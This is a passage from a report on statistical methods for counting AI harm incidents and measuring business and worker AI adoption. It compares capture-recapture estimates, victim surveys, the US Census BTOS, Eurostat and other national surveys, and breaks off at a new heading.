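Two lists with entirely separate sources can still produce an estimate that is too low if some incidents are easier to find than others. For example, if 200 famous incidents each have a 90% chance of being in each list, and 800 obscure ones each have a 10% chance, each list will have about 260 incidents, with about 170 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 400 instead of 1,000. In this example, estimating the famous and obscure incidents separately gives the correct totals of 200 and 800. A statistics office could likewise make separate estimates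 for deaths, frauds and wrongful refusals, or for English-speaking and other countries, but it can't separate incidents by a difference it doesn't know about.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If a researcher misses 30 of the 120 matches in the first example, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,333. Such misses are likely when the records omit the AI system's name, or when the two databases store different facts. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that AIID and AIAAIC have different data structures. The estimate is also too high if one database's editors deliberately look for incidents that others have missed, as AIID's lead editor did in Kosovo, because this reduces the overlap.

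There seems to be no published count of how many incidents AIM, AIID and AIAAIC have in common. The closest thing to one comes from Allmendinger and colleagues, who merged the three databases. They grouped records that shared a link or had similar text and dates within 45 days of each other, then used a language model to identify which of these described the same incident. This left 2,872 incidents from AIID and AIAAIC combined and another 6,129 found only in AIM. They instructed the model to keep records separate when a match was uncertain, because a wrong merger would lose an incident rather than just leave a duplicate. This rule is sensible for building a dataset, but in capture–recapture a missed match inflates the estimated total.

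A rough calculation from these figures shows how misleading the formula can be. AIID's numbering had reached 1,697 and AIAAIC had over 2,000 incidents, about 3,700 in all. Only 2,872 remained after the merger, so the overlap may be around 800, and the formula would then give a total of a little over 4,000 AI incidents. But AIM alone had 6,129 incidents that were in neither database. The overlap is a guess, because some records may have dropped out for other reasons, such as dating from before 2016. However, the overlap would have to be less than half as large for the formula to give even the 9,001 incidents the team already had.

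Capture–recapture would work better with lists compiled from different sources. For voice-cloning fraud, a statistics office could compare the cases that banks detect with the complaints that victims make to the police. The lists would still be partly dependent, since banks often tell customers to call the police, but neither would rely on press coverage. A third list would help the office check whether the first two were dependent. Even with more lists, the method could not account for incidents that had no chance of appearing in any of them.

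Companies could also use the method internally. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies it to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and sets out six conditions for using it when logs of the agents' actions are incomplete.

### Asking people whether they were harmed

Crime surveys exist because many victims never go to the police. Interviewers ask a random sample of people what has happened to them, whether or not they told anyone. The same approach would work for some AI harms. If 100 people in a sample of 10,000 had lost money to a scammer who used a cloned voice, a country with 50 million adults would have about 500,000 victims, give or take 100,000. If the police had 25,000 complaints on file, the reporting probability would be about 5%.

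That percentage is realistic for fraud. Mengesha and colleagues cite research for the US Federal Trade Commission, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017. It found that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. The table applies this rate to investment scams in the United States in 2025.

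| Source | Number |
|---|---|
| AIID entries that match deepfake investment scams | 21 |
| Investment-fraud complaints to the FBI that mention AI | About 4,400 |
| Victims, if 4.8% of them complained | About 92,000 |

The last figure is probably too high for the kind of fraud these people described. They lost $632 million, or about $144,000 per complaint, and somebody who loses that much is more likely to complain than somebody who loses $50 on a fake weight-loss pill. But many victims won't have realised that the scammer used AI. The FBI's complaints don't show which error is larger, but a survey could if it asked victims how much they lost, whom they told and why they thought AI was involved.

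Surveys have their own errors. People forget small losses and remember events as more recent than they were, so a fraud from 18 months ago may be counted in an answer about the past year. Crime surveys can reduce this second error by interviewing the same people repeatedly and excluding incidents they already reported in the previous interview.

Victims may also be wrong about whether AI was used. A man who gets a call from his "daughter" asking for money can't easily tell whether he heard a cloned voice or a person imitating her on a bad line. It is better for a survey to ask first what happened, then whether AI was involved, with "don't know" as a possible answer. The office can then publish one figure for all impersonation scams and a range for those that used AI.

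Rare harms require enormous samples. This table gives the number of victims that a survey of 10,000 people would expect to find, and the sample it would need for a margin of error of 20% of the estimate:

| Harm affects | Victims among 10,000 people | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | About 9,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | About 96,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | About 9.6 million |

False answers make this worse. If a harm affects one person in 1,000 but one respondent in 200 says yes by mistake, the estimate will be about six times the true figure, and a larger sample won't correct the error. Surveys also miss victims who have died, so they can't be used to estimate the most serious harms. They work best for harms that are common, memorable and easy to recognise. Mengesha and colleagues recommend them for sexual deepfakes made without the victim's consent, which they consider common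 enough for a population survey to detect.

Some victims can't report a harm because they don't know about it. If a model rejects a woman's job application because of her sex, she will usually see only a polite email. She may wrongly suspect discrimination or fail to notice it, so asking her won't help. Testers can instead send employers pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the results. An office can then multiply the harm rate they find by the number of applications to estimate the total number of incidents.

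Wrongful arrests based on facial recognition are even harder to estimate. Mengesha and colleagues found that the American Civil Liberties Union had documented two cases a year from 2022 to 2024. They also found records of about 60,000 facial-recognition searches by seven federal agencies over roughly five years, but no full inventory of searches by state and local police, who do most of this work. Because the gap between documented and possible cases was so wide, they declined to estimate the number of wrongful arrests. That was the right decision, since a made-up figure could end up in a government's plans. Courts and police forces could supply a better figure if they had to record every arrest that began with a facial-recognition match and the outcome of each case.

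### The harms that go missing most often

News databases are best at recording sudden, dramatic harm to an articulate English speaker by a product that is obviously AI. Mengesha and colleagues rank algorithmic bias cases that reach the courts in the middle for how well they are recorded, along with terrorism-related incidents that governments keep quiet for security reasons. They rank slow, subtle and widespread harms lowest, especially harms to marginalised people or people in remote places.

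Chronic harm has no obvious date, so it doesn't make the news. A warehouse worker whose scheduling software leaves her a little more tired each month has no single event to describe to a reporter. A survey can still detect the harm if it asks about her health and working conditions instead of asking about an "incident".

Diffuse harm is harder to detect because even the victims can't tell that they were harmed. Suppose a video app's recommendations raise the share of its million teenage users who sleep badly from 20% to 21%. The app has caused 10,000 more teenagers to sleep badly, but none of them can know whether they would have slept well without it. Only a comparison of large groups, like the one that linked rofecoxib to heart attacks, could reveal the difference. It would require data on who used the app and how much, and a way to rule out the possibility that teenagers watch more videos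 because they sleep badly.

Victims of private harm know about it but don't want to tell anyone. Someone who has confided in a chatbot about suicide, or whose face appears in a pornographic deepfake, has good reason to avoid journalists and perhaps an interviewer at the door. An anonymous online questionnaire will probably get more honest answers. For chatbots, companies' logs are another source because they contain the conversations.

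Harms to children are often both chronic and private, and children depend on adults to report them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* draws its 1,331 incidents involving children from AIM (1,143), AIAAIC (141) and AIID (47), so a government that used only AIID would have seen very few of them. The collection under-counts harms that build up slowly and includes no child's own account.

Two of its cases illustrate which harms to children get recorded. At a school near Baltimore in 2025, a weapons detector flagged a student's bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. A 14-year-old boy formed a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot over several months and then took his own life. The police response made the news immediately. The 14-year-old's growing dependence was recorded only because he died, and a child who becomes just as dependent but survives will probably never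 be recorded.

Children may also suffer harm from AI they have never used. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo in 2023, students used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes. A survey limited to children's own use of AI would have missed the harm to these girls.

Teenagers do answer surveys about AI. In a survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media, cited by Mengesha and colleagues, 52% of US teenagers said they regularly used AI companions, and 12% used them for emotional support. A statistics office could ask a similar sample whether a chatbot had ever encouraged them to hurt themselves, or whether anyone had made a fake sexual image of them. The office would usually need a parent's permission, and some of the children at greatest risk have parents who would refuse.

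## Surveying how widely AI is used

A statistics office surveying AI adoption has an advantage over anyone counting incidents, because it starts from a list of the firms that could be using AI. But the result depends heavily on what the office asks and who answers. Estimates of AI use at work in the United States in autumn 2025 ranged from about 10% to 78%.

### How the Census Bureau makes its figure

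The Census Bureau draws the sample for its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) from the Business Register, its list of American businesses. The Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) explains the steps. The Bureau first removes businesses that have closed and a few kinds that the survey doesn't cover, such as farms, railways and religious organisations. It sorts the rest by state and industry and picks the same proportion from each group, about 1.2 million businesses in all. It then divides these into six panels of about 200,000 and contacts one panel every two weeks, so it contacts each business every 12 weeks. After a year it draws a new sample.

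Firms don't have to answer the survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of about 10% for the 12 weeks from November 2025, when about 117,000 businesses replied.

The Bureau uses weights to correct for some kinds of firms replying more often than others. Suppose it invites 900 small firms and 100 large ones. Ninety small firms reply, and 18 of them use AI. Twenty large firms reply, and 8 of them use AI. The raw share is 26 out of 110, or 24%. But each small firm that replied represents ten invited firms, and each large one represents five. The weighted share is (18 × 10 + 8 × 5) ÷ 1,000, or 22%. The real calculation adjusts for size within each state and then for size within each industry.

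Weighting can't correct the estimate if AI users are more likely to reply than other firms of the same size, state and industry. If 20% of firms use AI, and 12% of users reply but only 9.5% of non-users, the survey will show 24%. A bigger sample wouldn't fix this. A gap like this in reply rates could easily arise, because the Bureau collects answers online and sends most invitations by email, which may suit firms that like new software. The Bureau warns that its published margin of error doesn't include such biases.

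About 20,000 firms reply to each survey, which should keep sampling error to little more than half a percentage point, but the figure varies more than that. It fell from 18.9% in late January 2026 to 17.5% two weeks later, then rose to 18.2%. These swings probably reflect differences between panels rather than real changes in AI use, since a different panel answered each time. Averaging six consecutive surveys is safer because it covers every panel once.

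Figures for large firms need even more care. In September 2025, the investment company Apollo published a chart that seemed to show AI use falling among firms with at least 250 employees. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes a version of the chart on which the share fell from about 14% in July to 12% in August. The decline may not have been real, because only about 440 firms of that size reply to each survey and the Bureau had replaced its whole sample in mid-July.

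Firms can also answer "do not know", and about one in ten does. The Bureau keeps these firms in the total when it calculates the share that use AI. At the end of 2025, the published figure was 18%. Leaving these firms out would have raised it to about 20%. If all of them had been using AI, the true figure would have been about 28%.

Slower surveys can get far more firms to reply. *A.I. Adoption in America* (2024) used the Bureau's Annual Business Survey, whose first round went to more than 850,000 firms and had a response rate of 69%. The survey asked about the previous year, so it could not have kept up with the spread of chatbots. But the Bureau could use a survey like this to check the fast one, by asking the same question about AI in both and comparing the answers.

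### Eurostat's list of technologies

Eurostat's figures come from a yearly survey of firms with ten or more employees. National offices give each firm a list of AI technologies, and the firm counts as an adopter if it uses at least one. data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* gives the results for the EU:

| Year | Share of firms that use AI |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.7% |
| 2023 | 8.1% |
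| 2025 | 20.0% |

Adoption barely changed in the first two years, then more than doubled in the next two as generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) became widely available. In 2025, more than 60% of firms in information and communication used AI, compared with generally less than 12% in construction, transport and hospitality. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that small and medium-sized firms lagged behind large ones in adoption in every country studied.

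A list spares firms from deciding what counts as AI. A manager who would say "no, we don't use AI" may still recognise "software that analyses written text". The list also lets researchers study each technology separately. Colajanni found that image recognition and process automation were most strongly linked to labour productivity, although more productive firms may be more likely to buy such systems.

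But the items on the list now overlap. In 2025 about 12% of EU firms used AI to analyse text, 10% to generate images, video or audio, and 9% to generate text, speech or code. One chatbot subscription can do all three, so a firm that ticks three boxes may not use AI any more than a firm that ticks one. Eurostat also has to update the list, and whenever it adds an item, some firms will become "adopters" without changing anything.

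Eurostat does not seem to have published an EU figure for 2026 yet, but some national results are out. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise from 38% in 2025 to 55% in 2026. Among firms with at least 100 employees, the share was 83%. Finland's rise can't be used to predict the EU's, because Finland's 2025 share was already almost twice the EU average. The release also uses a new industry classification, so its figures for particular industries may not be comparable with last year's.

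### Three versions of one question

When the Census Bureau added AI to BTOS in September 2023, it asked about the previous two weeks: "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" The Bureau chose this narrow wording to capture significant use of AI, according to Allen (2026) in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* contrasts producing goods or services with simple tasks such as drafting emails.

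The Bureau then interviewed some respondents and found that many had answered "no" even though they used AI. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the results. Some didn't think their business produced goods or services, so they thought the question did not apply to them. Others said no at first, but it emerged later in the interview that they used AI for hiring, accounting, project management or research, or had it built into their ordinary software.

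Only the first of the two groups clearly made a mistake. A consultant who uses AI to write reports for clients but doesn't think of reports as "goods or services" answered the old question incorrectly. A bakery that uses AI only for its accounts was right, since it doesn't sell accounts. The Bureau's new wording corrects the consultant's answer and also widens the definition to include the bakery.

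| Collected | Key words in the question | Share that said yes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to early October 2025 | "in producing goods or services" | 3.7%, rising to about 10% |
| 17 November 2025 to 18 October 2026 | "in any of its business functions" | 17.3%, rising to 24.6% |
| From 19 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

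The early figures come from Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, and the later ones from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

The first change was followed by a jump of nearly eight percentage points, almost all of which came from the new wording. A government shutdown had stopped the survey in October and early November 2025, so some of the jump could be real growth during the gap. But the old series had been rising by about four points a year, which would add only about half a point in eight weeks. The Bureau started a new series because combining the old and new figures would have falsely shown a sudden boom in AI use.

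The second change followed Executive Order 14434, which required the Bureau to call AI "Super Intelligence". Willison wonders whether the new name will confuse firms. The change has had little visible effect so far. The figure dropped by 0.4 points and then rose by 0.8, both well within the usual swings. It had been climbing by about half a point per survey since early August, so the new wording may have lowered the figure by up to a point. But the Bureau also changed the examples, replacing terms such as "natural language processing" with "SI-powered data analysis" and other practical uses. If the name made some firms less likely to report using AI and the examples reminded others that they used it, the two effects would partly cancel out.

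### Whether the new question was worth a broken series

The chief critic of the old question is Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software. Ramp's rival measure, based on what its customers pay for, showed 46.6% of businesses using AI in December 2025. Kharazian argues that much AI use is in back-office jobs such as finance and customer service, which the old wording missed. A Census economist who worked on the survey told Kharazian that the change was a mistake because the Bureau could no longer track growth from 2023.

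Because the survey question changed, the figures cannot show whether firms are taking up AI faster than before. On the old question, adoption grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025. On the new one, it grew by 7.3 points, or 42%, between November 2025 and early October 2026. Growth seems to have sped up in percentage points but slowed relative to the starting level.

Multiplying the old figures by a single factor to match the new ones would not work well either. The overall figure rose by a factor of about 1.8 when the wording changed, but Allen's results show that the factor was about 1.5 for professional services and 2.6 for manufacturing. The difference makes sense, because a factory that used AI only in its offices had good reason to answer no to the old question, whereas a consultancy sells its office work. The more manufacturers a state has, the more a single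 factor would understate its past adoption.

The old series still shows when AI use for production began to spread faster, so Kharazian goes too far in saying that the change made the old data essentially worthless. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted two straight lines to the series and found that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. The date is tentative because Poleg estimated from the data where the lines should meet.

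The Bureau was right to change the question, since the old one confused people and missed a growing share of AI use. But it should have asked both versions for a while. If a random half of each panel had received the old wording and the other half the new, about 10,000 firms would have answered each, enough to measure both shares to within a percentage point. Six months of this would have shown how answers to the two questions differed by industry and firm size. The methodology document doesn't mention an overlap for either change.

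### Firms, employees and who answers for them

In the United States, 57% of firms have fewer than five employees, while the largest 0.9% employ more than half of all staff. A share of firms therefore mostly describes small businesses. It can be a very different number from the share of people who work with AI, as these figures for late 2025 show:

| What the figure counts | Source | Share |
|---|---|---|
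| Firms that used AI in the last two weeks | BTOS | 18% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | BTOS | 32% |
| Firms whose workers used AI for tasks in the last six months | BTOS supplement | 23% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | BTOS supplement | 41% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | Real-Time Population Survey | 41% |
| Workers who used it every day last week | Real-Time Population Survey | 12% |
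| Firms that use AI, weighted by number of employees | Survey of Business Uncertainty | 78% |

The Real-Time Population Survey polls individuals, and the Survey of Business Uncertainty, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, polls executives. Allen compares both with BTOS and thinks the estimates differ mainly because large firms use AI more and have more weight in some of the surveys.

Weighting by employees can explain only part of the gap between BTOS and the executives. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, published after Allen's note, gave an employee-weighted BTOS figure of 32%. This closes 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78% and leaves 46 unexplained.

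Allen suggests some possible reasons for the gap. Executives may know more about their firms than whoever fills in the Census form, or may feel pressure to say that they are using AI to become more efficient. Firms that answer BTOS may also think the question covers only substantial use. Other surveys of executives give similarly high figures. In the Dallas Fed's *Texas Business Outlook Surveys* (2026), two-thirds of 313 Texas firms said they used AI, and *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found 69% across four countries. The simplest way to find out why the results differ would be to ask the executives the Census Bureau's exact question.

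Workers' and employers' answers also conflict. Firms with 41% of employees told the Census Bureau's BTOS that their workers used AI for tasks, and 41% of workers told the population survey that they used generative AI. Both figures could be accurate only if nearly everyone at those firms used it and almost nobody elsewhere did, though the comparison is inexact because BTOS leaves out government employees and the self-employed. More likely, many employers don't know that their staff use AI, or some workers overstate their use.

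The BTOS supplement partly supports the first explanation. Workers used AI in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms said the business used it. Although the question about workers covered six months and the one about the business covered two weeks, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* concludes that workers sometimes use AI where the firm has not formally adopted it, and that the reverse also happens.

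Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) describes a plan to repeat the supplement and to move three AI questions, including one on generative AI, into the regular survey. To save time, the Bureau would ask these three questions only of firms that say they use AI. The survey would then miss generative AI use at firms that don't report using AI but whose staff use it on their own initiative, which managers are least likely to be supervising. The Bureau should ask every firm about its workers' use of AI, even if this makes the form slightly longer.

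Some surveys measure AI use by household. A Census survey from June 2025 asked whether someone in the household had used AI in the past two months, so an adult who had never used it would answer yes if their teenager had. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) cites this survey for its statement that 57% of Americans have used AI tools, though the survey didn't measure individual use. Eurostat asks people about their own use, and found that 32.7% had used generative AI in the previous three months. The figure was 64% for people aged 16 to 24 and 7% for those aged 65 to 74.

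### What a yes or no leaves out

Most people who use AI at work don't use it every day. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs, 35% had used it in the past week and 12% had used it every day. Daily use had grown by about a third in a year, roughly as fast as overall use. A Gallup survey that Allen cites found a lower rate of daily use, 8% of workers in mid-2025. For a government concerned about reliance on AI, the share of workers who use it daily is more informative than the share who use it at all.

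Someone who uses AI every day might ask it one question or work with it for eight hours. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, although more than two-thirds of them used it regularly. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* (2026) reports new Census data on how much faster workers finish tasks with AI. Time saved is useful to economists, but it doesn't measure use. For example, a lawyer who spends an hour checking a chatbot's mistakes has used AI for an hour but may have saved no time.

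The BTOS supplement measures how broadly firms use AI, based on whether they reported using it in each of 15 business functions. Of the firms using AI, 57% named three or fewer functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% said workers used it for writing or editing, 50% for finding information or technical help and 47% for analysing documents.

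Counting the business functions in which a firm uses AI is more informative than asking only whether it uses AI, but the count can still mislead. A bank that uses AI only to decide on loans and a florist who uses it only to write advertisements would each report one function, even though the bank's model may affect thousands of people a day. Judging which use is more likely to cause harm would require knowing how many decisions the AI makes and whether anyone checks them.

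The supplement's closest question to this is whether AI performed tasks that employees used to do. Two-thirds of firms that used AI said it only supplemented their employees' work. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced just a small number. But the questionnaire itself, the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), has no question about supervision. An AI system that drafts replies for a clerk to approve and one that sends them without review could both be performing "a task previously done by an employee".

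Surveys can measure how much autonomy firms give AI. A Eurobarometer survey in October 2026 found that 42% of smaller and mid-sized EU firms used AI or algorithmic management, meaning software that helps managers to organise and assess work. According to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), most described their use as limited and experimental, and only 2% fully automated decisions. The 2% figure is much more informative about autonomy than the 42%, and it is worth tracking every year because it could double without any change in the share of firms that use AI.

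### What developers can see

The companies that run AI systems have records of how people use them, so they can measure how intensively people use AI without relying on anyone's memory. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with its Claude models by the kind of task and by whether the user hands the task over or works on it with the model. Microsoft's AI diffusion reports estimate the share of working-age people in each country who use AI, starting from data on the use of its own products. These reports include information that official surveys barely collect, and a company can produce them within weeks.

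Developers can also break usage down by place. *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, a post on the economist Alex Imas's Substack, reports that American states with more knowledge work use AI more. It also finds little sign that late-adopting countries and regions are catching up. Surveys would need very large samples to show the same patterns for small areas.

But each company sees only its own customers. Ramp's figures show that 46.6% of businesses paid for AI in December 2025, with 36.8% paying OpenAI, 16.7% paying Anthropic and 4.3% paying Google. Even OpenAI would have missed about a fifth of the businesses that paid for AI. Adding up the three companies' customers would give 57.8%, which is too high because many businesses pay more than one company. Ramp's figures don't include people who use a free version or get AI as part of other software, and Ramp's customers may differ from American businesses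 as a whole.

A change in a company's market share can look like a change in AI adoption. If a million Spaniards switch from one chatbot to another, the second company will report a surge in Spain, even though no more Spaniards are using AI. Similarly, a company that wins many programmers from a rival will report that coding makes up a larger share of its customers' use.

Usage data also rarely show who is behind an account. A conversation about a contract could come from a law firm, a tenant or a student. Statistics offices know what kinds of firms they survey, but not what their staff type into AI tools. An office could combine the two sources by asking a random sample of firms for permission to match their survey answers with their usage records, which AI developers would supply in confidence. The office would publish only totals.

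Developers also decide what to release, so they can change their categories, stop publishing or leave out an awkward result. Outsiders usually can't check how conversations were classified because the conversations are private. A statistics office, by contrast, has to announce its methods and publish even when the figures are embarrassing. Developers' data are therefore a valuable supplement to official surveys, but a government shouldn't depend on them for a series it needs to keep going for ten years.

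### Asking about AI agents

The current surveys barely distinguish chatbots from AI agents, which can book travel or change a company's software. BTOS has mentioned "virtual agents" as an example of AI since 2023, but the latest wording makes clear that this means agents for customer service. A firm that moves from a chatbot that answers questions to an agent that pays invoices would answer "yes" before and after.

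A survey could start with a few questions about what the AI is allowed to do:

| Possible question | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| In the last two weeks, did AI take any actions for this business, such as sending messages, changing records or making payments? | Use of agents |
| Did a person approve these actions beforehand, check them afterwards, or neither? | Autonomy |
| Could the AI spend money, see customers' data or change software that other people rely on? | How much damage a mistake could do |
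| About how much did this business pay for AI that took actions? | Intensity |
| Did anyone have to stop the AI or undo something it had done? | Near misses and minor harm |

The first question avoids the word "agent" because companies use it for everything from a simple chatbot to a system that works unsupervised for days. Given the trouble with the phrase "goods or services", it would be wise to test each question in interviews before sending it to 200,000 firms.

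Surveys should not ask how many agents a firm has. One program may start a hundred copies of itself for an afternoon and then shut them down, so a firm could truthfully answer one, a hundred or zero. Firms can report spending more easily because it appears on an invoice, but the price of AI changes quickly. If a firm's spending doubles while the price per unit of computing falls by 90%, its use has grown twentyfold. The office would therefore need a price index for AI, like the ones it has for food and rent. Allen also calls for more research on the price and quantity of the text that models process.

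The hardest problem may be finding someone who knows the answers. An accountant knows what the firm paid but perhaps not whether anyone checked the agent's work, while the engineer who set it up may know about the checks but not the price. About one firm in ten is already unsure whether it uses AI at all, and many more would struggle with questions about supervision. The office could let firms pass parts of the form to different people, as they often do with long surveys, or ask the detailed questions once a year instead of every two weeks.

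Few small firms are likely to give AI agents much freedom, so the office should also sample large firms more heavily. BTOS picks the same proportion of firms from every group, which gives it only about 440 replies from large firms in each survey. If 2% of those firms let AI act without approval, that would be about nine firms, and chance alone could nearly double or halve the number from one survey to the next.

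## Making figures comparable across countries

In official surveys in early 2025, 7% of American firms and 20% of EU firms said they used AI. But in surveys of workers, Americans reported more use than Europeans. In January and February 2026, 43% of American workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% of workers in six European countries.

In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared the worker surveys they ran with the official ones. They conclude that the US is ahead, and that the firm surveys seemed to show the opposite because the two statistics offices asked different questions.

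### A prediction of 34% and a result of 17%

The Census Bureau's 7% covered only AI used in producing goods or services, while Eurostat's 20% covered AI used for any purpose. Eurostat also asks AI-using firms what they use it for, and only about 21% name production, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), a summary by the same team. Marketing and sales (35%) and organising the business (31%) are more common. About 4% of EU firms therefore use AI for production, compared with 7% of US firms.

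Across Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production, and the two shares tend to be higher in the same countries. Bick and colleagues used this pattern to predict how many American firms would have reported using AI if the Census Bureau had asked about any purpose. They predicted 34%, about the same as in the Netherlands. But when the Bureau widened its question in November 2025, only 17% of firms said yes.

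| | EU, early 2025 | US, early 2025 | US, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI for production | 4% | 7% | Not asked |
| Use AI for any purpose | 20% | 34% (predicted) | 17% |

Firm size explains some of the gap between 34% and 17%. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees. Without them, the American prediction falls to 30% and the actual result rises to 19.4%.

Eurostat's list of eight technologies, which helps managers recognise AI, probably explains more. In the winter of 2023–24, the Census Bureau tried a list of 18 technologies, and 8.8% of firms reported using at least one of them in production, compared with 5.0% on the standard question. The list question also covered six months instead of two weeks, so the list may account for only part of the difference. If the same ratio held in November 2025, the 19.4% would become 34%, above the predicted 30%.

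But that prediction is based on American use in early 2025, which kept rising afterward. By October about 10% of American firms used AI for production, and the same method predicts 45.4% from that figure. The ratio from the list question would raise the actual 17% to only about 30%, leaving 15 percentage points of the gap unexplained.

The prediction may also be wrong. The correlation between the two kinds of use is 0.86, so production use explains about three quarters of the variation in any-purpose use between European countries, and the prediction for any one country can be far off. Sweden has the highest production use in Europe, at 9%, so a prediction for a country at 10% goes beyond the data. Researchers could test the method by predicting each European country's any-purpose use from the others and checking the error.

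The difference between the two production questions is a bigger problem. Eurostat's covers "production or service processes", and its examples are predictive maintenance, finding defective products, drones and assembly robots. A consultancy that drafts its reports with a chatbot might think none of this applies to it, but could easily say yes to the American question about "producing goods or services". If so, the European ratio of five is too high to apply to the US, and the American lead of 7% to 4% may also be partly due to the wording.

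American AI adoption in late 2025 could plausibly have been anywhere from 19% to 45% if measured by Eurostat's method. The EU's figure was 20% at the start of 2025, up six points from a year earlier. The firm surveys therefore don't establish whether the US or the EU was ahead.

The worker surveys are better evidence, because Bick and colleagues asked about 3,000 people in each country the same question during the same two weeks. The American lead was even wider in time spent. American workers used generative AI for 5.2% of their working hours, about twice the share in the UK, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy. The respondents came from a commercial online panel, which may attract people who like technology, but this would distort the comparison only if it did so more in some countries than in others.

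Worker surveys, like firm surveys, are not comparable when they ask different questions. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, found that 55% of British workers used AI for work or education in May and June 2026. Bick and colleagues had found 36% in the UK a few months earlier, but they asked only about using generative AI for work. Comparing the 55% with the American 43% would wrongly suggest that Britain was ahead.

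### What each office asks

The table shows how much the official questions to firms differ. Words in quotation marks come from the questionnaires or the published results.

| Survey | What firms report | Period | Firms covered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, until October 2025 | "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" | Last two weeks | All sizes | 7% (early 2025) |
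| US, from November 2025 | The same, but "in any of its business functions" | Last two weeks | All sizes | 17% (November 2025) |
| EU | "Does your enterprise use any of the following AI technologies?" | Now | 10 or more employees | 20% (early 2025) |
| UK | Use of at least one AI technology, such as large language models or image processing | Now | All sizes | 25% (December 2025) |
| Canada | Use of AI in "producing goods or delivering services" | Last 12 months | All with employees | 12.2% (spring 2025), 19.2% (spring 2026) |

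The British figure comes from ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026), and the Canadian figures come from Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026).

At the end of 2025, 25% of British firms used AI, compared with 18% of American firms, yet British workers used it less than American workers did. The UK's list of technologies may again be the reason. The British figures may also not be comparable over time, because the ONS often adds, removes or amends questions, as its July 2026 release warns.

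Canada's question is close to the old American one, but it covers the past year instead of the past two weeks. Suppose 10% of firms use AI every week and another 8% use it once every two months. All 18% would say yes to a question about the past year, but only the weekly users and about a quarter of the others, or 12% of firms, would say yes to one about the past two weeks. So although 12.2% of Canadian firms said yes in spring 2025 and 7% of American firms had said yes a few months earlier, these figures don't show that Canadian firms were ahead.

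Leaving out small firms can raise or lower a country's measured rate of AI use. In early 2025, excluding them lowered the American rate from 7.0% to 6.3%, because the smallest firms used AI more than average for production. By November, when the question covered all business functions, excluding them raised the rate. In Britain in June 2026, 35% of firms with ten or more employees used AI, compared with 28% of smaller ones. A statistical office can't correct for a different size cut-off by adding a fixed number of percentage points, but it can easily publish separate figures by firm size.

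The surveys also cover different industries. The EU figures that Bick and colleagues use exclude finance. In Canada, 40.4% of finance and insurance firms use AI, about twice the national average, so leaving them out would lower Canada's overall rate.

Translation can change survey answers in ways that are hard to notice. Eurostat's list includes AI that automates workflows. If a translator chose an everyday word for "automating", some firms that only use spreadsheet macros might tick the box. A more technical word might lead some firms that do use AI to leave it blank. National offices could find such problems by interviewing a few dozen managers in each language about what they thought the question meant.

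Countries also differ in how many firms reply. Statistics Canada received 9,251 responses from a sample of 21,105, or 44%, while the US BTOS gets about 10%. If answering is compulsory in one country and voluntary in another, firms enthusiastic about AI may be over-represented in the voluntary survey.

The choice of respondents can affect measured AI adoption more than the choice of country. Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives found that 65% of German firms used AI, compared with 26% in Eurostat's survey. Bick and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. The executive survey seems to include too many large firms, at least in the US, where about 30% of its firms have at least 100 employees, compared with 2% of all firms. It also asks executives about their own use of AI just before asking about the firm's, which may lead them to confuse the two. Eurostat's respondents are unlikely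 to have known less about their firms' AI use, since Eurostat asks for the person in charge of IT.

Weighting by employees raises the adoption figure less than one might expect. In the American part of the executives' survey, the figure is 78% with the weights and 69% without them.

The threshold for counting a firm as an AI user can greatly change the reported adoption rate. A European Central Bank study of about 6,000 euro area firms found that around 70% used AI to some degree in 2025, but only 7% called their use significant, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026).

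### Which country an incident belongs to

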